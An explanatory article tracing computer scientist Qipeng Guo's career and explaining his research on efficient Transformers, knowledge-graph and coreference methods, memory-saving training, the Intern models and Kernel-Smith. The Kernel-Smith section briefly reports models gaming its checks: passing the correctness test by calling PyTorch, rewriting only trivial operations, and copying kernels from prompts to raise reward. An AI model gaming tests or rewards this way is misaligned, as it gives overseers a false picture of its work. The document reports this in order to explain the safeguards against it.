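# Qipeng Guo: from Fudan NLP to Shanghai AI Laboratory

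## Who is Qipeng Guo, and how did he get from Fudan to Shanghai AI Laboratory?

Qipeng Guo is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP). He trained at Fudan University in Shanghai, worked for several years with an Amazon research lab there, and now works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. His latest documented affiliation is in *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, March 2026), which presents a system in which language models write fast code for graphics chips. Guo is the twentieth of its 21 authors and one of its three corresponding authors, who are the contacts for a paper and often its senior members. He gives an email address at the institute. In mid-2026, his profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, listed him as a member of "Intern Large Models", the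 account that carries the institute's models. Neither the paper nor the profile gives his job title.

Two of the labs on this path have almost the same name. AWS Shanghai AI Lab belongs to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and its researchers use amazon.com addresses. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a separate organization that develops the InternLM and Intern-S1 models, and its staff use pjlab.org.cn addresses. A footnote about an internship "at Shanghai AI Lab" could mean either, so the email address is usually the safer clue.

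### Transformers and the cost of attention

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most current models are Transformers, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A Transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer the tokens exchange information by self-attention. The network computes three new vectors from each token's current one: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the text, which gives one relevance score per token. It then scales the scores down, turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the average of all the values under those weights. In the notation of Guo, Qiu and colleagues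 (2019), in *Star-Transformer*, this is

Att(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

where q is the query of the token being updated, K and V hold the keys and values of the whole text, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

Every token does this with every other, so a text of n tokens needs n × n scores. Each score takes about d multiplications, so a layer needs on the order of n²d multiplications. Going from a thousand tokens to ten thousand raises the number of scores per layer from a million to a hundred million. Memory use also grows with n² if the program stores all the scores. A good part of Guo's early work is about avoiding this quadratic growth.

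### Fudan, 2015 to 2019

The first paper on his page at dblp, a computer science bibliography, is about computer vision rather than language. In *First Step toward Model-Free, Anonymous Object Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2015) built a program that follows an object through a video without identifying what kind of object it is. Quan Gan and Guo, both at Fudan, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Zheng Zhang, of New York University and its Shanghai campus, and Kyunghyun Cho, of New York University. They gave the example of self-driving cars, for which locating an obstacle is more urgent than identifying it.

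Many trackers of the time used only the latest pair of frames, so small errors accumulated and an object that passed behind another was easily lost. Gan and colleagues instead used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. For each frame, a convolutional network (the standard design for images) extracts visual features. The recurrent network combines these with its memory and its last predicted position, then outputs two corners of a box around the object. The team trained the whole system beforehand on synthetic clips of random shapes moving across random backgrounds among clutter, so it needed no retuning while tracking. The tracker worked under varied noise and with unfamiliar shapes, but the tests also used artificial video, so they don't show how well it would work on real footage.

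By 2018 Guo had turned to language. That year he posted a paper on generating text from tree structures with Zhang and two Fudan researchers, Xipeng Qiu and Xiangyang Xue. Qiu is the most important collaborator of Guo's career. Fudan University lists him as a professor in its NLP group, and his team there now publishes its work on large language models under the name OpenMOSS. All three worked with Guo again in February 2019 on *Star-Transformer*, which introduced a variant of the Transformer that needs less computation. Guo was first author and Qiu was corresponding author. Xue coauthored papers with Guo until 2021. Either Fudan professor could have been Guo's formal supervisor, but neither claims the role on these papers.

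In a footnote to *Star-Transformer*, Zhang noted that he had done the work at NYU Shanghai and was "now with AWS Shanghai AI Lab". Nine months later Guo was there too. *BP-Transformer* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2019), another design for long texts, lists him under both Fudan and the Amazon lab, with an amazon.com address and a note that he did the work as an intern. It also lists Gan, his partner on the tracking paper, who was by then at Amazon. Guo seems to have followed Zhang to the company, judging by the dates and shared names, but neither man confirms this in these papers.

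### The Amazon years

Guo's internship had very probably turned into a job at Amazon by the autumn of 2022. In 2020, *CycleGT* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2020) still listed him under Fudan, again with an internship note. In October 2022, *DORE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) listed him under "Amazon AWS AI" alone, the same affiliation as Zhang. It marked Yuqing Yang, listed under Fudan, as an intern, but not Guo. *Dual Cache for Long Document Neural Coreference Resolution* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023), from July 2023, follows the same pattern. None of these papers confirms that he was an employee or gives a starting date.

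His main collaborators in this period, besides Zhang and Qiu, were Xiangkun Hu of Amazon and Yue Zhang of Westlake University. Much of their work was on structure in text, meaning who is who and how the people and things in a document relate.

*CycleGT* deals with knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Allen Forest, genre, hip hop). It covers two tasks, turning a graph into sentences and extracting a graph from sentences. Training a program for either one normally takes many texts that people have matched with graphs, and these are scarce. WebNLG 2017, a standard collection, had about 18,000 pairs, compared with 4.4 million sentence pairs in a common dataset for machine translation. Guo and Zhijing Jin, who contributed equally, wanted to train without any matched pairs.

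Their method borrows from machine translation, where one can check a translation by translating it back. It starts with a pile of texts and a separate pile of graphs:

1. The text-to-graph model reads a real text and produces a graph, which may be wrong. The graph-to-text model then learns to recover the original text from that graph.
2. The graph-to-text model reads a real graph and writes a text. The text-to-graph model learns to recover the original graph from it.
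3. The two steps alternate, and as each model improves it supplies better practice material for the other.

Only the second model in each round learns, because the first model outputs discrete words or a discrete graph. The usual training method passes small corrections backwards through a network, and it cannot pass them through discrete output. The team therefore had to alternate between the two models.

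On WebNLG 2017, the graph-to-text model scored 55.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The same architecture trained on matched pairs scored 56.4, and the best earlier method without pairs scored 37.7. From text to graph, the method scored 58.4 on F1, against 60.6 with supervised training. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The WebNLG results somewhat overstate how well the method works on unpaired data, because the texts and graphs were originally paired. Even after the team separated them, every text still had a graph with the same content somewhere in the dataset. GenWiki is a fairer test because its 1.3 million texts and graphs have no such matching. There, Guo and colleagues beat the best rival unsupervised method by 11.47 BLEU points on a cleaner subset and by 6.26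 on the full data.

Another weakness is the assumption that each graph corresponds to roughly one text, when many sentences can express the same facts. *Fork or Fail*, a 2021 conference follow-up by Guo, Jin and others, addresses this by adapting the same cycle to mappings where many texts share one graph.

*DORE* also deals with extraction, this time from whole documents. Earlier generative systems wrote out each pair of entities and their relation in words, which caused trouble because one person may appear under several names and the output soon becomes very long. Guo and Yang, again equal contributors, gave every entity and every type of relation a number. The answer becomes a grid with entities along both sides, which the model outputs row by row as short numerical codes. On the benchmark DocRED, this and related changes raised the F1 score of a generative model from 51.36 to 60.67.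 Numbering alone raised it to 55.10. A larger gain came from including some of the empty cells in training, since only about 3% of entity pairs in DocRED have any relation and the model was otherwise never trained to answer "none". With additional, automatically labelled training data, the system reached 65.26, still below the 67.53 of the best classifier in the comparison.

*Dual Cache*, the last of the Amazon papers with Guo as first author, is about coreference resolution, which means working out that "Marie Curie", "she" and "the physicist" refer to the same person. Older systems compare every mention with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of mentions, much as attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Newer systems process the text from left to right and compare each new mention with a limited list of entities, called a cache. When the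 cache is full, they usually drop the entity that has gone unmentioned for longest.

That rule fails when a text changes subject. An article about Marie Curie may turn to her husband and then to radium, and by the time it returns to her, the program has removed her from the cache. Guo and colleagues found that 11.1% of mentions caused such a cache miss. In LitBank, a collection of literary texts, 6% of the entities caused 97% of the misses. These were the main characters, who appear often overall but are absent for long stretches.

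The solution is to add a second cache. The first still drops the entity that has gone unused the longest, which suits entities that matter for only a few paragraphs. The second drops the entity with the fewest mentions, so it keeps the protagonists. For each new mention, the program scores every entity in both caches and a "new entity" option, picks the best, and updates that entity's count. An entity moves into the second cache once its count is high enough. Because the scheme changes only how entities are cached, it also works with models that other researchers have already trained.

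The team reports that the two caches reduce misses by up to half and save up to 83% of inference time compared with models without a cache. On LitBank, a fiction dataset, the system with 50 places in all scored 78.8, against 72.9 for a single cache of the same size and 78.6 for a model that remembers every entity. It took 1.95 seconds, compared with 5.17 for the model that remembers every entity. But the results were weaker on WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles, where the same setting cut the time from 13.72 seconds to 2.20 but the score fell from 63.5 to 59.9. The team also annotated a whole book by hand, *Animal Farm*, with 1,722 mentions of 20 characters, and reported a gain of 10 points over the baseline with 70% less time. However, this is a single book with few characters who come up constantly, which is the kind of case the second cache should handle well. *MEIC-DT* (2025), a later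 paper on coreference in long texts, lists the method among the mainstream supervised approaches.

### Back to Fudan, then to Shanghai AI Laboratory

In June 2023, *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2023) listed only a Fudan affiliation for Guo. The paper presents a method for training large models with less memory. He had probably left Amazon by then. *Dual Cache* came out a month later with his Amazon affiliation, but conference papers appear months after submission and tend to keep the affiliation under which the authors did the work. His role at Fudan after he returned is unclear.

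The first signs of Guo's move to Shanghai AI Laboratory are in his list of co-authors. Hang Yan, who had co-written *DORE* while at Fudan, was at the laboratory by October 2023, when *AdaLomo* (Lv, Yan and colleagues, 2023) improved on the memory-saving method. Guo was still listed under Fudan on that paper. Dahua Lin appears as his co-author on dblp from January 2024. In March 2024, Guo, Yan, Lin and Kai Chen all co-wrote *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes one of the laboratory's openly released models. The report lists four institutions, including Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but does not match people to institutions. Chen and Guo are also both corresponding authors on *Kernel-Smith*. These co-authors suggest that Guo moved around the turn of 2024, but the affiliation lines in the table below only place the move between October 2023 and March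 2026. Guo was still publishing with Zheng Zhang as late as December 2024 and with Qiu in 2025.

| Date | Paper | Affiliation given for Guo | Internship note for Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Gan and colleagues, object tracking | Fudan University | No |
| February 2019 | Guo and colleagues, *Star-Transformer* | Fudan University | No |
| November 2019 | Ye and colleagues, *BP-Transformer* | AWS Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | Yes, at the Amazon lab |
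| June 2020, revised December 2020 | Guo and colleagues, *CycleGT* | Fudan University | Yes, at the Amazon lab |
| October 2022 | Guo and colleagues, *DORE* | Amazon AWS AI | No |
| June 2023 | Lv and colleagues, memory-saving training | Fudan University | No |
| July 2023 | Guo and colleagues, *Dual Cache* | Amazon AWS AI | No |
| October 2023 | Lv and colleagues, *AdaLomo* | Fudan University | No |
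| March 2024 | Cai and colleagues, InternLM2 | Team-wide list only | No |
| March 2026 | Du and colleagues, *Kernel-Smith* | Shanghai AI Laboratory | No |

His degrees are harder to date than his jobs because dblp lists no thesis under his name and these papers don't include a graduation year. His Fudan email name ends in 16, and other Fudan authors have similar pairs of digits after their names. The digits may mark the year of enrolment, though this is only a guess from the pattern. If so, he began a degree in 2016, a year after the tracking paper.

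The publication list also needs some care, because several people can share a romanised Chinese name and databases sometimes merge them. In May 2025 dblp listed 44 conference papers, 3 journal articles and 67 preprints for Qipeng Guo, with many works counted both as a preprint and in final form. The object tracking paper is the entry most likely to raise doubt, since it is the only one on that subject and is three years apart from the rest. But it lists Guo's affiliation as Fudan, and Gan and Zhang appear with him again at Amazon's lab four years later, so it is almost certainly his.

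## How did his early designs make the Transformer cheaper?

Guo's early designs save computation by letting each token exchange information with only a few others. One reason for this was that the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. In *Star-Transformer*, Guo and colleagues also objected that a standard Transformer has no built-in assumption about which connections matter, so it has to learn even basic facts about language from its training data, such as that neighbouring words tend to belong together. They expected that fewer, better-placed connections would reduce computation and make the network easier to train on small datasets.

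### Star-Transformer

Star-Transformer has a node for each of the n tokens and one extra node, the relay, which summarises the whole text. Each token node links to its left neighbour, its right neighbour and the relay. The first and last tokens are also neighbours, so the tokens form a ring with the relay at its centre. This makes 2n links instead of the standard Transformer's n². Two distant tokens can still exchange information in two steps through the relay.

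At the start, each token node holds its token's embedding, a vector that represents the token before it has any context. The relay holds the average of all the embeddings. The network then alternates between two updates:

1. It updates all the token nodes. For token i it collects five vectors: the left neighbour, the token's own current vector, the right neighbour, the original embedding and the relay. It then applies attention to these five only:

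   Cᵢ = [hᵢ₋₁; hᵢ; hᵢ₊₁; eᵢ; s]

   new hᵢ = MultiAtt(hᵢ, Cᵢ)

2. It updates the relay by applying attention to the relay's old vector and all the new token vectors, H:

   new s = MultiAtt(s, [s; H])

MultiAtt runs ordinary attention several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own learned weights. After several rounds, the program can use the relay and a summary of the token nodes to classify the text, or use the token nodes alone to label individual words.

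The first update handles five vectors per token and takes about 5nd multiplications, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vectors. The second takes nd, so a layer needs about 6nd, compared with n²d for the standard Transformer. With n = 1,024, that is 6,144d instead of 1,048,576d, or about 171 times fewer. The actual reduction is smaller because these counts leave out work that both designs do, such as computing the queries, keys and values.

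The team compared the two designs without pre-training, the step in which a model trains on a large body of general text before it learns a particular task.

| Test | Training examples | Transformer | Star-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of film-review sentences | 8,000 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Average of 16 small review datasets | 1,400 each | 82.78 | 86.98 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 550,000 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
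| CoNLL 2003, finding names in news text (F1) | 15,000 | 86.48 | 90.93 |

Star-Transformer was more accurate than the Transformer on all 16 small datasets and about 4.5 times as fast, averaging 10.94 milliseconds per batch compared with 49.31. The texts averaged 109 tokens, a length at which the speed-up would be about 18-fold based on the formulas alone. The gap widened with text length. On the dataset with the shortest texts, which averaged 22 tokens, Star-Transformer took 12 milliseconds and the Transformer took 14. On the dataset with the longest texts, which averaged 201 tokens, they took 12 and 77. The team cut all texts off at 256 tokens to fit the standard Transformer on one graphics card, so these tests don't cover very long documents.

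The team removed each kind of link in turn to see what it contributes. One test was an artificial task called masked summation, in which the network gets 200 vectors and has to add up the 10 that are marked. The marked vectors may be far apart, so the task depends on long-range connections. The error rose from 0.0284 to 0.1536 without the relay links, but only to 0.0359 without the ring.

The result was the opposite on real language. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.0 to 77.6 without the ring, but only to 84.0 without the relay links. On CoNLL 2003, the score fell from 90.93 to 79.36 without the ring and to 89.35 without the relay links. So most of the benefit on these tasks came from connecting neighbouring words. This is plausible for short sentences, which have few important long-range connections.

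The relay also makes Star-Transformer unsuitable for models that write from left to right, as Ye and colleagues noted nine months later. Such models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. Because the relay summarises the whole text, it would leak the tokens to be predicted back to earlier positions during training. Giving every position its own relay, limited to the earlier tokens, would stop the leak. But each relay would have to process all the tokens before it, so the computation would again grow with the square of the text's length.

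Guo was first author on two related designs from the same year. One, described in a journal article on low-rank and locality-constrained self-attention, combined compressed attention for distant words with a narrow band of attention around each word. *Multi-Scale Self-Attention for Text Classification* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) gave each attention head a window of a different width. This raised the average on the same 16 small datasets from 82.78 to 86.34, slightly less than Star-Transformer had achieved.

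### BP-Transformer

BP-Transformer, on which Guo was second author, replaces the single relay with summaries of many sizes. "BP" stands for binary partitioning, which cuts the text in half, then keeps halving the pieces until each is a single token. A text of n tokens yields 2n − 1 pieces, counting the n tokens and n − 1 longer spans. Each piece is a node in the network.

A span node gathers information from all the tokens inside it. A token node gathers information from its surroundings, in finer detail nearby than far away. On each side it takes roughly the k nearest tokens, then k spans of two tokens, then k spans of four, and so on. Since the spans double in size at each level, a few levels cover a long text. Any two tokens are at most two steps apart, as in Star-Transformer, but a token no longer depends on one vector for everything outside its immediate neighbourhood.

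The number of connections grows in proportion to k·n·log(n/k). For n = 1,024 and k = 4, this is 4 × 1,024 × log₂(256) = 32,768, up to a constant factor, compared with 1,048,576 for full attention. A larger k keeps more detail but requires more computation, and if k is larger than the length of the text, the design becomes an ordinary Transformer. The program selects the left and right context separately, so a model that writes text can use the left side alone.

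BP-Transformer's largest gain in classification came on longer texts. On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 294 tokens, it scored 92.12, against 90.50 for Star-Transformer and 89.24 for the standard Transformer. On SST's short sentences, it scored 52.71, about the same as Star-Transformer's 52.9.

Ye and colleagues also tested the design on tasks that Star-Transformer could not do, including predicting text character by character. Researchers measure the error on this task in bits per character. With k = 64 and a context of 8,192 characters, BP-Transformer reached 1.02 on Enwik8, a dataset taken from Wikipedia, and 1.11 on Text8, a similar dataset. It matched the best earlier design in the comparison, which learns how far back each attention head should reach, and beat Transformer-XL, a well-known design for long texts, which scored 1.06 on Enwik8. Shortening BP-Transformer's context to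 512 characters raised its error on Enwik8 to 1.07.

The translation results show more clearly why the coarse summaries are useful. The team translated Chinese TED talks into English and gave the model varying amounts of the preceding text. The standard Transformer got worse with more context, with its BLEU score falling from 18.85 with none to 15.55 at the longest setting, 128. BP-Transformer's score rose from 19.19 with none to 19.84 at a setting of 32, and was the same at 128. The dataset is small, and the team attributes the difference to BP-Transformer's built-in structure, which they say makes it less likely to overfit, or memorise its training examples. On a much larger English–German dataset, where overfitting is less of a danger, BP-Transformer's best setting scored 27.6, compared with 27.2 for the team's own standard Transformer, and two of its four settings did worse than the standard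 design.

BP-Transformer used less graphics memory than the Transformer at every length tested. It was slower on short texts because it has about twice as many nodes, but its speed stayed steady as texts grew, while the Transformer's dropped sharply. To get this speed, the team had to write its own low-level code for graphics chips, because standard software is built for large, regular blocks of numbers and can't take advantage of scattered connections.

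### What became of the two designs

Both papers date from 2019, when pre-training was becoming the norm. Guo and colleagues left pre-trained models such as Google's BERT out of their comparison to isolate the effect of the architecture, and named pre-training as future work. This was a fair test of the design, but it also put the standard Transformer in its weakest position. A model that has already been trained on billions of words has less need of a ring to learn that neighbouring words matter. Higher accuracy on small datasets therefore became a weaker argument for Star-Transformer, though it still had the advantage of needing less computation.

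Something very like the relay node soon appeared in better-known designs. *Big Bird* (2020), from researchers at Google, combines links between neighbours, random links, and "global tokens" that exchange information with the entire text. It describes the global tokens as critical to its performance. The idea did not necessarily come from Guo's paper, since the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) traces it to other designs, among them Set Transformer and Longformer.

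The most direct later test is one that Guo worked on himself, as third of seven authors. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Dense Graph Do You Need for Self-Attention?*, treated each design as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention links as edges, and looked for a score that would predict which graphs work well. They divided a measure of how much information gets through by a measure of cost:

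- The cost is the average number of links per token multiplied by the number of steps between the two most distant tokens.
- The information measure follows the shortest paths between the most distant tokens. A node with many links can take in only a small share from each, so the score multiplies by 1 / (number of links) at every node along a path. It adds up the results for all the shortest paths between the two tokens, and the pair with the lowest total sets the value for the whole graph.

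For N tokens, full attention has a computational load of about N and an information measure of about 1/N, so it scores about 1/N². A star has the same information measure but a small constant computational load, so it scores higher, at about 1/N. But all the tokens share one central node, which the team judged to be a bottleneck. After they corrected for it, the star's score dropped to about 1/N², no better than full attention's.

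Their alternative is a hypercube, which has no central node. The program gives each token a binary label and links tokens whose labels differ in exactly one digit, choosing the labels so that neighbouring words are always linked. With 1,024 tokens, each has 10 links, and any two tokens are at most 10 steps apart.

On Long Range Arena, a benchmark with inputs of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the hypercube averaged 62.07, full attention 60.67 and the star 59.95. The hypercube trained 15.8 times as fast as full attention at a length of 4,096. The star ranked low, but it was practically level with the patterns behind Longformer (60.00) and Big Bird (59.99), and nearly all of its deficit against full attention came from Pathfinder, a task that involves deciding whether a line connects two points in an image. The proposed score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but over only five graphs, which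 did not include the star. BP-Transformer was not in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also pre-trained a hypercube version of BERT. It averaged 82.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 82.0 for a standard BERT that they trained in the same way. So sparse attention could also work in pre-trained models, at least in those that analyse text. At the lengths people then used for BERT, the hypercube version trained only 1.1 times as fast as the standard one with 128 tokens and 1.4 times as fast with 512.

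Star-Transformer was harder to apply to language models that write text. Ye and colleagues had objected to its relay, and *Memformer* (2020) raises the same objection to global tokens in general. These tokens must not pass information to earlier positions, but without them a sparse attention pattern may no longer connect a token to everything before it. The models behind today's chatbots write from left to right, so this problem excluded Star-Transformer from what became the main use of Transformers. A 2025 paper that Guo and Qiu helped write lists it among the designs that struggle to match standard attention at generating text from left to right.

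### Later work on the cost of attention

That 2025 paper is one of two in which Guo returned to the problem, this time for large language models. His early designs fixed in advance which tokens could exchange information, and each design required training a new model. The later methods start from an already trained model and reduce what it has to process or store.

Memory now accounts for a large share of the resources a Transformer uses. A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model stores these in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

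Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAttention*, with Guo as third of ten authors, let a model work with texts far longer than those it trained on. Models usually fail on such texts partly because they have never encountered such high position numbers. ReAttention gets around this without further training:

1. It stores the keys without any position information.
2. At each step it keeps the first 32 tokens of the text and the latest 4,096. From everything in between, it picks the keys that best match the current query.
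3. It takes a passage of 32 tokens around each pick, up to 127 passages in all.
4. It puts these pieces in order, numbers their positions afresh, and runs ordinary attention on them.

The total is 32 + 4,096 + 127 × 32 = 8,192 tokens, the limit of LLaMA3-8B, one of the models tested. The full text still has to fit in memory, and the selection step compares the query with every stored key, though custom GPU code keeps the extra time low.

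On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, LLaMA3-8B scored 35.03 with ReAttention and 35.48 with full attention stretched to longer texts by a standard method. StreamingLLM, which keeps only the beginning and end of a text, scored 32.49. In another test, which required finding one sentence hidden in a very long text, the team extended the context of a small model, Qwen2-1B, from 32,000 tokens to 4 million.

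However, a method that searches by similarity can find one odd sentence fairly easily. On RULER, a tougher benchmark, ReAttention scored 66.57 at 16,000 tokens, against 88.13 for the stretched full attention. On a task that required looking up one entry among many random strings, it scored 15 against 95. Liu and colleagues reported these results and argued that such text is rare in practice. It is rare in ordinary prose, but logs and database tables can look much like it.

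*Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the size of the cache directly. Qipeng Guo is the fourth of its nine authors; the second author is Bin Guo. The February preprint lists Qipeng Guo under Shanghai AI Lab, so he had joined by then. The paper's method, MHA2MLA, converts existing models to a form of attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. This form stores one short vector per token instead of full keys and values, and the model can compute what attention requires from that vector.

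The main obstacle is that models such as Llama encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, and the shortcut that makes DeepSeek's method efficient doesn't work on rotated numbers. The team measured how much each pair can contribute to the attention scores, kept the rotation for the most important eighth, and removed it from the rest. They then compressed the unrotated part of the keys together with the values, using a standard technique that approximates a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. Finally, they briefly trained the converted model on 1% or less of the original amount of data to recover its accuracy.

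In Llama2-7B, each head normally stores 256 numbers per token, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. After conversion, one setting stores 80 (16 rotated and 64 compressed), which makes the cache 68.75% smaller. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 brings the total reduction to 92.19%, and performance on LongBench drops by 1%, according to the published version.

The 4-bit storage thus accounts for much of the headline figure, since it cuts the cache by 75% on its own with no loss on LongBench, according to the preprint. The conversion is valuable because it allows a smaller cache than shorter numbers can achieve alone without a large drop in score. When the team used only 2-bit storage, the cache shrank by 87.5%, but the LongBench score fell from 27.4 to 21.2. With conversion and 4-bit storage together, the cache was even smaller and the score was 26.9. Ji and colleagues did not test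 models with more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

*TransMLA* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presented a rival method the same year for converting models to the same DeepSeek format. It reports that, before any retraining and with the cache 68.75% smaller, performance fell by 1.65% with its own method and by 21.85% with MHA2MLA. This comparison puts MHA2MLA at a disadvantage, because MHA2MLA relies on retraining to recover performance, but it does suggest that the *TransMLA* conversion loses much less performance before retraining.

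## What has he worked on in large language models?

Guo's first papers on training large language models were about memory use. He has since worked on models that Shanghai AI Laboratory released, on the data and settings for training such models, and on the Kernel-Smith system.

### Training with less memory

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After each batch of text, the program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The usual procedure calculates all the gradients before updating any parameters, so memory has to hold a second set of numbers as large as the model.

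Lv and colleagues introduced LOMO, short for low-memory optimization, in June 2023. Guo was fourth of five authors on the conference version and, according to dblp, fifth of six on the preprint. Gradients become available one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. LOMO updates each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready and then discards the gradient, so it never stores the full set.

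For a model with 65 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the sums are:

- Weights alone: 65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB
- Weights and gradients: 2 × 130 GB = 260 GB
- Memory of eight graphics cards with 24 GB each: 192 GB

The eight cards can hold the weights, with 62 GB left for intermediate results, but not the weights and gradients together. LOMO therefore made it possible to train all 65 billion parameters of a model on one machine with eight RTX 3090s, which are Nvidia gaming cards. Lv and colleagues cut memory use to 10.8% of that of a standard setup, though part of the saving came from existing techniques they combined with LOMO.

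LOMO saves memory partly by applying the same learning rate, or step size, to every parameter. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adapts the step size to each parameter, but it has to store two running averages per parameter to do so. At four bytes each, these would add 520 GB for the 65-billion-parameter model. AdaLomo, on which Guo was third of five authors, restored adaptive step sizes with little extra memory. For each matrix of weights, it stores one number per row and one per column and uses them to estimate a value for each parameter. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 stored numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Lv and colleagues reported that AdaLomo performed about as well as AdamW.

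### InternLM2 and the Intern-S models

InternLM2 is a family of general-purpose language models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues first trained the models to predict text and code in passages of about 4,000 tokens, then in passages of 32,000 so that the models could handle long documents. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers and the language model learns to produce answers with higher scores. The author list is mostly alphabetical, so Guo's position in it doesn't show how much he contributed.

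The laboratory's next line of models specialises in science because, according to *Intern-S1* (2025), openly released models had nearly caught up with closed ones in popular fields but were far behind in many scientific ones. Intern-S1 is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only 28 billion of its 241 billion parameters for any one token. The team continued its pre-training on 5 trillion tokens, more than 2.5 trillion of them scientific, and then used reinforcement learning on over 1,000 tasks. Guo is again one of many authors listed alphabetically.

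He also co-wrote *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to Intern-S1 with one trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. The team quadrupled the number of experts in that model and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. About 270 billion of these tokens came from scientific PDFs. A program cut out the figures, formulas and tables, and other models wrote detailed captions for them, because the original captions often don't describe what is in the figure.

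A model with so many experts has to spread them across several devices. If the router sends most tokens to experts on one device, the other devices wait and the busy one may run out of memory. The team therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one per device, and had the router pick the best expert in each group. Every token then uses eight experts, and every device does the same amount of work. Performance depended on which experts each group started with. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it held up when every group started with experts that had been the old model's first or second choices, but fell by more than 20 points when the groups started with anything from first to eighth choices.

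Guo had previously worked on a similar problem as second of ten authors on *Turn Waste into Worth*, a 2024 paper about the tokens that a router drops when too many go to the same expert. This makes him a plausible contributor to the routing in Intern-S1-Pro, but the model's report does not confirm it. Its section on author contributions lists only names, in reverse alphabetical order, and not what each person did.

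Intern-S1-Pro did very well on some scientific tests. On SciReasoner, which covers 149 tasks in several sciences, it scored 55.5, compared with 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 13.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gaps are probably this large mainly because Intern-S1-Pro was trained on the same kinds of task, such as reading DNA sequences, which general models are rarely trained on. Gemini 3 Pro did better on tests that rely more on understanding images, scoring 69.0 to Intern-S1-Pro's 63.3 on microscopy questions. It also led on general knowledge and coding.

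The team also compared Intern-S1-Pro with a smaller model specialized in biology. Both learned from the same biological data, and Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of 21 tasks, averaging 52.45 against 39.24. Zou and colleagues took this as evidence that a large general model can learn more from specialist data. However, they had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

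*Intern-S2-Preview* (August 2026) describes the next generation, whose main model has 397 billion parameters. The model is meant for longer scientific tasks that involve planning and using software tools. The team trained one version for reasoning and another for working with tools, then trained a single model to imitate both. The title page lists only the "Intern-S2-Preview Team". Guo upvoted the collection on Hugging Face and liked one of the models, but that isn't evidence that he worked on them.

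### Kernel-Smith

Guo's role is clearer in Kernel-Smith, since he is a corresponding author. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices. Researchers usually write their models in PyTorch, a software library that comes with ready-made kernels. A custom kernel can be much faster, for example by combining several operations so that it doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory. But few people can write good ones, and finding the best version usually takes many attempts.

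Du and colleagues automate these attempts with an evolutionary search:

1. The system starts with a piece of PyTorch code and asks a language model to write a faster kernel that does the same job.
2. It runs the kernel and checks whether it compiles, whether its output matches PyTorch's, and how fast it is.
3. It stores the result in an archive that keeps both the best kernels and a variety of different ones.
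4. It gives the model a selection from the archive, along with timings and error messages, and asks for a better version. The cycle then repeats.

Keeping a varied population makes the search less likely to get stuck on an early idea. It also makes accurate timing essential, because a lucky measurement can keep a bad kernel in the population and skew every later round. The team warmed up the chip before timing, repeated each measurement and removed outliers, which kept timing variation within 1%.

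A model can also pass the correctness test without producing a new kernel, most easily by calling PyTorch itself, which runs at about the original speed. Kernel-Smith checks at runtime that the program executes the generated kernel. Du and colleagues found by hand that strong closed models sometimes rewrote only a trivial operation, such as an addition. These kernels are valid and pass the runtime check, but they have little practical use.

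To train their own model, the team collected 59,000 PyTorch modules from public code on GitHub. They ran the search on these modules with an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and kept over 200,000 successful steps as training examples. The first step, from PyTorch to a new kernel, only had to produce correct output, while later steps also had to make the code faster.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, and the results depended heavily on which search steps they used. When they used every step, the prompts for later steps already contained very good kernels, so the model learned to copy them. This raised its reward but improved the model little. First steps alone were too easy and too unlike the rest of the search. Training only on the steps that had brought the largest gains worked best. For each of these steps, the model wrote eight candidates, and its reward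 was the speed-up over the kernel it had started from.

The main test was KernelBench, a standard set of PyTorch tasks at three levels of difficulty. Every model ran in the same Kernel-Smith search for 40 rounds. The speed-ups below are averages relative to PyTorch, and any kernel slower than PyTorch counts as zero.
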